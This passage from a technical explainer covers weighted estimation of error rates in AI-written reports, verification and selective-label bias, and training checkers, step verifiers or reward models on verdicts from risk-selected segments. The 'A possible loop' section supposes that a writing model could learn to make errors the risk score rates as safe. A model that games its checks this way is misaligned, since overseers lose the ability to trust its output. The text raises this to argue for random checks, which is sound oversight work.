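| Group | Claims | Reviewed | Claims each review stands for | Found wrong | Estimated wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second model agreed | 289 | 89 | 3.25 | 2 | 6.5 |
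| Second model disputed | 11 | 11 | 1 | 3 | 3.0 |
| All | 300 | 100 | | 5 | 9.5 |

Dividing 9.5 by 300 gives a rate of 3.2%, compared with 5% without weights. The paper says that ignoring the weights would overstate the rate "roughly threefold", but its own figures give a factor of about 1.6.

The team's bootstrap interval is 0.7–6.7%. Webber's method, applied to the same counts, gives roughly 1.3–7.9%. Both intervals are wide because just two errors in the random group account for two-thirds of the estimate. A third error in that group would have raised the estimate to 4.2%.

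These weights only extend the results from the 100 reviewed claims to the 300 they came from. The team's estimate of about 452 wrong claims among the 14,274 accepted ones also depends on how it drew the 300. Taking 75 claims from each of the four ways of finding passages is reasonable if the verifier accepted a similar number with each, but the paper doesn't say how the team picked the 75. It also defines accepted claims as those the verifier found either supported or unverifiable, while the 300 include only supported ones. If the 14,274 include unverifiable claims, those could not have been selected. And because the verifier checked the same answers four times, the estimate of 452 counts some mistakes more than once.

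GPT-5.4 wrote the answers and also served as the second judge, so it may have accepted its own mistakes. That could make the grouping less useful but would not bias the estimate. Here the grouping worked well, since 27% of the disputed claims were wrong, compared with 2% of the others. But a single physician decided which claims were wrong, and nobody measured how often another physician would have disagreed.

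The verifier's rejections were much less reliable than its acceptances. It rejected 606 claims, counting repeats, and the team audited every one. Only 44.7–50.6% were real errors, depending on how the system found passages. Most of the others agreed with the guidelines, and some followed a different source or edition. Counting every rejection as an error would have roughly doubled the error count.

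A single run caught 35.6–41.2% of the 59 distinct errors that the physician confirmed, and three runs together caught 71–80%. But the 59 include only errors that at least one run had flagged, so combining the two audits gives a fairer estimate. If the 14,274 are all first verdicts, as the 300 were, the verifier caught 284 wrong claims and missed about 452, a catch rate of about 39%. Given the team's interval for the missed claims, that rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 75%. On the same assumption about first verdicts, about 4.9% of all claims were wrong before correction.

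The study also reports that 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error. This figure counts errors only among claims the verifier was still rejecting at the end, so it leaves out wrong claims the verifier had accepted. Each answer contained about seven accepted claims. If 3.2% of those were wrong and the errors were independent, about a fifth of the answers would contain at least one wrong accepted claim.

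### What to report

The result for the example could read, "An estimated 8.7% of the report's 1,000 claims are wrong, with a 95% Bayesian interval of 5.8–15.1%." The following details need to accompany it.

| Detail | Why the reader needs it |
|---|---|
| What counts as a segment and as an error | The same text has a higher error rate per sentence than per claim, and "unsupported by its citation" is not the same as "false" |
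| Which segments could be selected, and each one's inclusion probability | Others can recalculate the weights and see whether any segment had no chance of selection |
| Versions of the risk score and of the model that wrote the text | An estimate for one version may not hold for the next |
| Instructions to reviewers, including whether they saw flags | Flags change which errors people notice |
| Checks, errors and unsettled segments in each stratum | Readers can see how few verdicts the estimate may depend on |
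| How the analyst calculated the interval | Methods differ most when errors are few |

NCHS's *Reliability of Estimates* also asks analysts to consider the effective sample size and the interval's width relative to the estimate. None of the intervals here accounts for reviewer mistakes, so a team that has used planted errors to measure its reviewers' recognition rate should report that rate too.

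Readers will want to compare reports, and the intervals help keep them from mistaking chance differences for real ones. With two independent samples like the one in the example, the estimated error rates would have to differ by about 6 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

### Signs of trouble

The analyst should calculate how much of the estimate comes from each wrong claim. In the example, the single low-risk error accounts for 18% of the estimate, which would be 7.1% without it. In the cardiology audit, each error in the random group accounts for about a third of the estimate. If one verdict could change the decision, a second reviewer should check that claim, mixed in with claims from the same stratum that the first reviewer marked right. Rechecking only the influential errors would bias the estimate downwards, because it can remove errors but never add them.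 Reducing a large weight after seeing the verdict causes the same kind of bias.

Another sign is a low-risk stratum with more errors than the score predicts. If 2% of the 600 low-risk claims are wrong, 38 random checks will find three or more errors only 3–4% of the time, so three errors are good reason to doubt the score. Finding fewer than three is weak reassurance, because that would happen about 60% of the time even if 6% of the claims were wrong. Pooling the low-risk checks from five similar reports makes the test much stronger. Eight or more errors in the 190 checks would be about as rare at a 2% error rate as three or more in 38, but would occur almost 90% of the time at 6%.

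Risk scores can also drift when a developer updates the model that writes the reports or the one that scores them. Suppose the average risk score falls from 8% to 5% after an update, but the weighted checks still find about 8% of claims wrong over several reports. The scores are now too low, and the reports have not improved. Random draws keep the estimate unbiased, but an allocation of checks based on the old error rates may no longer suit the new strata.

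To tell which model caused the change, the team can keep a fixed set of old claims and score them again after every update. Since the claims stay the same, any change in their scores comes from the scoring model. Scores vary somewhat even when the model hasn't been updated, so the team should score the set several times. In the cardiology study, which ran the same model three times, only about 12% of the errors caught in any run were caught in all three.

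## Training a model on feedback from high-risk segments only

Human verdicts are expensive, so teams often want to reuse them as training data. They can refit the risk score, train a step verifier to judge each step of a solution, or train a reward model to score outputs so that a language model can learn to produce better ones. Below, "checker" means any model that learns from verdicts to predict whether segments are wrong.

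A model trained to check segments can learn the wrong base rate and miss whole kinds of error if all its training data come from high-risk segments. Weights can correct an estimated error rate for selective checking because the rate is an average, but the model has to judge single segments, including kinds that reviewers rarely or never checked. If the team repeats the process, new verdicts may correct the model only on the kinds of segment that the risk score already flagged.

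### A wrong base rate

The base rate is the share of all segments that are wrong. In the report of 1,000 claims, it is 8.2%, but 40% of the claims chosen by top-risk selection are wrong. A checker trained only on those claims will therefore overestimate the probability of error across the report as a whole.

If the base rate is the only difference, Bayes' rule provides an exact correction. It works with odds, p / (1 − p), and multiplies the checker's odds by the ratio of the two base rates' odds:

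corrected odds = checker's odds × (0.082 / 0.918) / (0.40 / 0.60) = checker's odds × 0.134

If the checker estimates a 50% chance that a claim is wrong, the odds are 1. The corrected odds are 0.134, or a probability of about 12%. An estimate of 90% becomes 55%, and an estimate of 88% becomes about 50%.

Multiplying all the odds by the same number leaves their order unchanged, so a reviewer who uses the checker only to rank claims can ignore the base rate. The base rate matters when the reviewer sets a threshold or combines several probabilities. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) scored a solution by multiplying its steps' probabilities of being correct. Suppose one solution has 20 steps, each with a 1% risk of error, and another has a single doubtful step with a 25% risk. The first is 82% likely to be entirely correct and the second 75%. A checker that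 had learned the 40% base rate would give them 23% and 29%, ranking the second solution higher even though it is less likely to be correct.

The correction is valid only if the wrong claims in the training data are typical of all wrong claims, and the right ones typical of all right claims. This would be true if the team had drawn 40 claims at random from all the wrong ones and 60 from all the right ones. Top-risk selection picks claims by their risk scores, so the condition usually fails. In the example, a high-risk claim has a 40% chance of being wrong, and the correction would lower that correct estimate to 8.2%.

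The effect of training a checker only on flagged claims depends on what information the risk score used. If the score used only features that the checker also sees, the checker's probabilities can be accurate for flagged claims without any correction, but it lacks data about the others. If the score used information that the checker doesn't see, the checker can learn a pattern from the verdicts that is false for unflagged claims.

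### Patterns that the selection creates

Suppose the risk score flags many claims that contain a number, but flags a claim without one only if a web search found something that contradicts it. The checker sees the text of each claim but not the search result. The counts below are invented to fit the example report.

| Claims | Flagged | Of these, wrong | Not flagged | Of these, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
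| With a figure | 80 | 28 (35%) | 120 | 18 (15%) |
| Without a figure | 20 | 12 (60%) | 780 | 24 (3%) |

A checker trained on the flagged claims learns to rate claims without figures as riskier, but among the other 900 claims, those with figures are wrong about five times as often as those without. Correcting for the base rate can't fix this, because it leaves the checker's incorrect ranking of the claims unchanged. Giving the checker the search result as an input would help, because it could then learn that a search result contradicting the claim signals an error, rather than a missing figure.

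Training only on feedback from high-risk segments is an example of the selective-labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on such data estimates something other than what was intended. In this case, the model estimates how likely a claim is to be wrong given that somebody already suspected it. The problem affects testing as well as training. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes the core difficulty as having to evaluate a new system with data collected under the old one.

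Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found an apparent reversal of this kind in heart medicine. They studied acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, which doctors can confirm only with an invasive test. They trained three models on electrocardiograms (ECGs) from patients who had the test to predict who would need a procedure to restore blood flow. The models' AUROC was 0.74–0.77 among tested patients. Among untested patients, the same models predicted serious cardiac events within 30 days with an AUROC of 0.38–0.48, which is worse than chance.

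Part of the drop may be due to measuring different outcomes in the two groups, since nobody knows which untested patients had the syndrome. The base rates also differed, with serious events in 49.7% of tested cases and 12.7% of untested ones, but this difference alone cannot push an AUROC below 0.5. Schubert and colleagues propose that the model learns to treat a normal ECG as a warning. Doctors send a patient with a normal ECG for the invasive test only if something else, such as symptoms or a blood test, is alarming, so tested patients with normal ECGs are often ill.

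Models trained on single forms of the syndrome support this explanation. Among untested patients, a model that predicted a type of heart attack with clear ECG signs had an AUROC of 0.69, while one that predicted unstable angina, which may leave no trace on an ECG, had an AUROC of 0.31.

In a simulation, Schubert and colleagues made 70% of the illness invisible to the model and varied how strongly testing depended on the hidden signs. With fully targeted testing, the AUROC among untested patients fell to 0.38. Weights based on the true selection probabilities prevented this reversal, but weights based only on the model's input did not. The table of claims shows why input-based weights were not enough, since 60% of the checked claims without figures are wrong however heavily those claims are weighted.

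A designed sample has a big advantage over medical records because the true probability of drawing each claim is known. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) relies on two assumptions to recover exact answers from selective labels. Whether a case has a label must depend on nothing relevant beyond the recorded features, and every case must have some minimum chance of a label. Researchers who use doctors' or judges' decisions have to assume that both hold, but a reviewer can ensure that they do by drawing claims at random, with recorded probabilities and the same minimum probability for every claim.

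### Verification bias in tests of the score

Medical researchers have long studied the same problem, which they call verification bias. It arises when only some patients who take a new test also get the definitive one. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only if the PSA level is above a threshold, such as 4 ng/ml, so they learn little about cancer in men whose level is below it.

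The two usual measures of a diagnostic test's accuracy are sensitivity, the share of ill patients it detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, if only patients who test positive get the definitive test, the estimated sensitivity is too high and the estimated specificity is too low.

The example report shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose a claim is flagged if it is in the high-risk stratum. That stratum contains 40 of the 82 wrong claims, a sensitivity of 49%, and it excludes 858 of the 918 right ones, a specificity of 93%. A reviewer who checks only the high-risk stratum finds 40 wrong claims and 60 right ones, all flagged. Those verdicts alone give a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. A checker trained and tested on such verdicts could appear to find every error while missing half of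 them.

The standard correction, by Colin Begg and Robert Greenes, estimates the rate of illness among verified patients at each test result and applies it to everyone with that result. For claims, this means weighting each stratum by its size. If the 22, 40 and 38 checks find 9, 4 and 1 errors, the estimated sensitivity is 40.9 / 86.7, or 47%. The estimate would be 58% if the reviewer had found no errors in the low-risk stratum instead of one, and 40% if the reviewer had found two. As its title indicates, the study that gives the PSA example found such corrections inadequate when the test misses few cases, as a good risk score does.

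The bias is easy to overlook. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, one review found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals, and another found that 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 had it without their authors recognising it.

A related bias occurs when everyone gets a definitive test but not the same one. In a study of lung scans for blood clots, only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the standard follow-up, an X-ray of the blood vessels. The researchers used a different standard for the other 74. A team would do something similar if it traced flagged numbers to the run that produced them but only checked whether unflagged numbers appeared somewhere in the files. Using the better test only for positives makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high.

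### Errors missing from the training data

Top-risk selection leaves 42 of the example's 82 errors out of the training data, including all 12 confident errors. The checker may still recognise the omitted errors if they resemble the 40 that reviewers found. But if they are of another kind, such as claims based on an outdated source, the checker has no examples to learn from, and more verdicts from the high-risk stratum will not supply any.

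Training normally minimises the average loss over all the data, where the loss measures how far predictions are from the verdicts. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) state in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* that if some items can never be selected, even a correctly weighted estimate of that average leaves out their share of the loss. In the example, if reviewers never check the low-risk stratum, a checker that accepts all 600 claims in that stratum has the same training loss as one that rejects them all, as long as the two agree on everything else. How the trained checker treats those claims depends on how it happens to extrapolate.

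Step verifiers have this kind of gap by design. Lightman and colleagues trained theirs only on steps up to and including the first wrong one, which simplified the comparison with models trained only on whether a whole solution was right and kept the cost of human labelling similar for both. The resulting model is suited to finding the first mistake in a derivation. Its training gives little reason to trust its judgments of later steps, so counting the independent mistakes in a derivation would require other data.

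Data selected to train one kind of model can also be unsuitable for training another. Lightman and colleagues published PRM800K, a dataset of 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems. Because they had chosen mostly solutions with wrong final answers, they warn that these solutions alone would be poor training data for a model that judges only whether the final answer is right. A team that shares its verdicts should publish the inclusion probabilities with them, since later users may want to train a different kind of model.

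### A possible loop

Suppose a team uses top-risk selection to check each report, then trains the model that writes the reports on the verdicts before it writes the next one. The training might correct only the kinds of error that the risk score already flags. If each round halved the errors in the high-risk stratum and left the others alone, the team would see the error rate among checked claims fall by three-quarters in two rounds, from 40% to 10%. The error rate of the whole report would fall by just over a third, from 8.2% to 5.2%.

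The writing model might also learn to make errors that the risk score rates as safe, since training never penalizes them. Refitting the score on the same verdicts would not help it detect these errors, because the verdicts cover only segments it rated as high-risk.

All of this is inferred from how the selection works, and none of the experiments described here tests it. The nearest evidence comes from Lightman and colleagues, who tried retraining the model that selected solutions for labelling as new labels came in. The process was unstable for reasons they couldn't diagnose, and it produced step verifiers no better than those trained without it. They still expected some form of retraining to help. Their method selected solutions that looked convincing, rather than risky ones, so the result neither confirms nor refutes the inference.

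Random checks at every level of risk would reveal such a loop and could break it, but slowly. Suppose each report contains 100 descriptions of method, 12 of them wrong, and the risk score rates all 100 as safe. If each description has a 3% chance of being checked, there is a 69% chance that the checks on one report include none of the 12 wrong ones. Over ten reports, the chance of checking no wrong descriptions falls to about 3%.

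### Weighting the training loss

The most direct remedy is to train with the same weights that correct the error rate. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, studied a learner that sees items one at a time. It sets a probability for each item, requests the label with that probability, and gives each labelled item a weight of one divided by it. The learner then chooses the model with the smallest weighted loss:

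weighted loss = (1/T) × Σ loss_t / p_t, summed over the labelled items

Here T is the number of items seen and p_t is the probability of requesting a label for item t. For any fixed model, the weighted loss is right on average, for the same reason as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. With the Neyman allocation in the example, 14 of the 100 training claims are wrong, but weighting reduces their share of the data to 8.7%, close to the true base rate. In the table of claims with and without figures, weighted verdicts from a random draw would also show on average that claims with figures are riskier, provided the unflagged claims could be selected.

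Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that this method eventually finds the best of the models under consideration if every probability is at least some minimum, p_min. In the worst case, this guarantee requires up to 2 / p_min² times as many labels as ordinary training, which is more than 2,000 times as many when p_min is 0.03. The actual increase may be smaller, but this limit is a reason to avoid very low probabilities.

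They also propose a rule that needs no fixed minimum. The learner keeps every model whose weighted loss so far is close to the best, and sets p_t to the largest difference in loss between any two of these models on the new item. If all the remaining models agree on an item, its label cannot help choose between them, so the learner can skip it. The rule works for choosing among a given set of models, but it does not reveal an error they all share. The exact rule is also impractical for large models because the learner has to keep track of every candidate. The researchers therefore used simplified versions in their experiments.

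### When weighting helps and when it hurts

An unbiased training loss does not always produce a better model. Farquhar and colleagues trained models on actively selected data with and without the LURE weights, which Kossen and colleagues later used for testing. Weighting clearly improved a linear regression. For small neural networks that classified images of digits and clothes, weighting removed the bias from the estimated loss, but the results were about the same or slightly worse.

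Overfitting is part of the explanation. A flexible model fits its training data too closely, so its training loss underestimates its loss on new data. Active selection favours hard items, which pushes the unweighted training loss up. In the neural networks, these two biases partly cancelled, so using weights to remove the selection bias left the overfitting bias uncorrected. The linear regression could hardly overfit, so its selection bias was by far the larger. Farquhar and colleagues therefore expect weighting to help more when overfitting is unlikely, when the selection probabilities are close to ideal, and when one class is rare. They expect it to matter less if the training data differ from the test data for other reasons.

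These networks had about 80,000 parameters, so the result may not apply to a reward model with billions. Still, it suggests that a risk score combining a few signals by logistic regression should normally be trained with weights, because it is close to the linear case. For a neural step verifier, the team can train one version with weights and one without, then compare them on randomly drawn segments that neither was trained on. If those segments had unequal chances of selection, the comparison should always be weighted, because overfitting no longer offsets the bias on segments outside the training data.

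Such a test needs many verdicts. The 300 claims drawn at random, 30 from each of ten reports, would include about 25 wrong ones. An AUROC of 0.81 estimated from all 300 would have a standard error of about 0.05, so the test could detect a large difference between two checkers but not a small one.

### Evidence that selective labelling saves effort

Selective labelling can produce better models for the same number of labels. The best-known result for step verifiers comes from Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, who estimated that their selection method was 2.6 times as data-efficient as uniform labelling. For each problem, they had a model write many solutions. Of the solutions they selected for labelling, 80% were the wrong-answer solutions that an early step verifier scored highest, and 20% were the highest-scoring of the rest.

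This is almost the opposite of top-risk selection, because it looks for errors that the checker rates as safe. It is possible in mathematics because a program can compare the final answer with the known one, so the team knew that these solutions contained a mistake before anyone read them. A market study has no known answer to compare against. The 2.6 figure therefore supports looking for errors the checker rates as safe where an independent test can find them, but it does not support labelling only what the risk score flags.

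The selection also left plenty of correct examples for the step verifier, which is trained on individual steps. In the main phase of data collection, only 13.2% of the solutions had correct final answers, compared with 85.1% in an earlier phase without this selection. But 74.1% of the labelled steps were correct, because even a failed solution usually starts with several sound steps.

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, chose which solutions to label by uncertainty instead. Their step verifier makes several predictions for each step, using separate output layers on one shared model. They request labels for a solution if, at any step up to the first predicted error, the average prediction is less than 95% confident or the predictions disagree noticeably. With half the labels, the verifier scored 0.673 on a test of finding the first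 wrong step, matching one trained on all 100,000 solutions. Random selection with the same number of labels scored 0.033 lower.

This method skips only the solutions that are easy for the verifier, so it is much less selective than checking the riskiest tenth of a report. It also has the usual weakness that a solution gets no label if all the predictions are confidently wrong about the same steps. Duan and colleagues averaged the loss over the selected solutions without weighting them, which is consistent with the finding that neural networks can do well without such weighting.

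Both studies measured the savings using labels from a larger model. Lightman and colleagues also collected human labels, but using people to compare selection methods was too expensive, so they used their largest step verifier to label data for smaller ones. People may be less reliable than such a model on the hard cases that these methods select.

### Unreliable labels on hard cases

*Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (Uy, 2026) tested this concern on three public datasets of tumour measurements, banknote features and gamma-ray telescope signals. A logistic regression model started with 20 correct labels and received 100 more, for cases chosen either at random or by uncertainty sampling, which picks the cases the model predicts closest to 50/50. Uy made some of the added labels wrong, either with the same probability for every case or with a higher probability for hard cases.

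With correct labels, uncertainty sampling's balanced accuracy was 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points higher on all three datasets, averaged over the whole run. Balanced accuracy averages the share of positive cases and the share of negative cases that the model classifies correctly. In a longer run on the tumour data, the advantage peaked at 2.5 points with 35 labels and shrank to 0.3 points with 400.

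Labelling errors concentrated on hard cases reduced uncertainty sampling's advantage over random selection more than evenly spread errors did, but only on the tumour data, at six of the eight error rates tested. Uncertainty sampling still beat random selection on average on every dataset, even with 30% of labels wrong. Uy also compared runs that had similar numbers of wrong labels and found no sign that errors on hard cases were especially harmful. On the telescope data, errors on hard cases did less damage than evenly spread errors at two of the error rates.

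Another result from the telescope data matters more for risk scores. With correct labels, uncertainty sampling raised balanced accuracy by 1.1 points but made the ranking worse. At a threshold that let through 10% of the background events, the share of real signals the model caught fell by 9.2 points. A model can learn the boundary between two classes without learning to order the cases far from it, and a risk score depends on that order. The study is small and uses simulated label errors and one simple type of model, but it shows that a team should test a checker on the task it will perform.

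### Labelling that adds to the reading

*Prioritize, Don't Decide* (Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues, 2026) audited a tool for academic hiring committees. The committee labels a few CVs as relevant or irrelevant, and the tool ranks the rest. It originally used uncertainty sampling to suggest which CV to label next. The team simulated this on 300 synthetic CVs in four tiers of 75, with the top two tiers counted as relevant. Across six budgets from 12 to 120 labels, uncertainty sampling labelled exactly one top-tier CV.

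The model ranked the CVs almost as well as it did with random labelling: with 120 labels, the rank correlation between its scores and the true tiers was 0.91, compared with 0.95. A separate rule in the tool caused part of that gap. The top-tier CVs probably had more of the same qualities as the second-tier ones, so the model could place them correctly without examples. Confident errors in a report may not be related in this way to the errors that reviewers find.

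The main drawback of uncertainty sampling was extra reading. The committee has to read every CV it labels, and only 22 of the 120 chosen by uncertainty sampling were relevant. To find 143 of the 150 relevant CVs (95%), it would have to read at least 121 more, or 241 of the 300 in total. In the simulation, it read 82% of the CVs with uncertainty sampling, 69% with random labelling and 65% with no labelling. However, the model trained with uncertainty sampling missed no relevant CVs in the test set, while the model trained on randomly chosen CVs missed 3–4%.

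The same accounting applies when a reviewer labels claims both to train the checker and to repair the report. In the example, no claim is more likely to be wrong than right, so the riskiest claims are also the most uncertain, and checking them serves both goals. The goals favor different claims when some are almost certain to be wrong, because those claims are risky but not uncertain. A team comparing ways to select claims should therefore count both the errors found and the improvement in the checker.

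Mohammadi and colleagues replaced uncertainty sampling with a rule that cycles through all four score bands, taking suggestions from the two middle bands twice as often as from the outer two. This resembles a stratified sample with extra checks where verdicts vary most. But the tool uses a fixed rule to choose suggestions within each band, so a team that also wants to estimate an error rate would have to choose them at random and record the selection probabilities.
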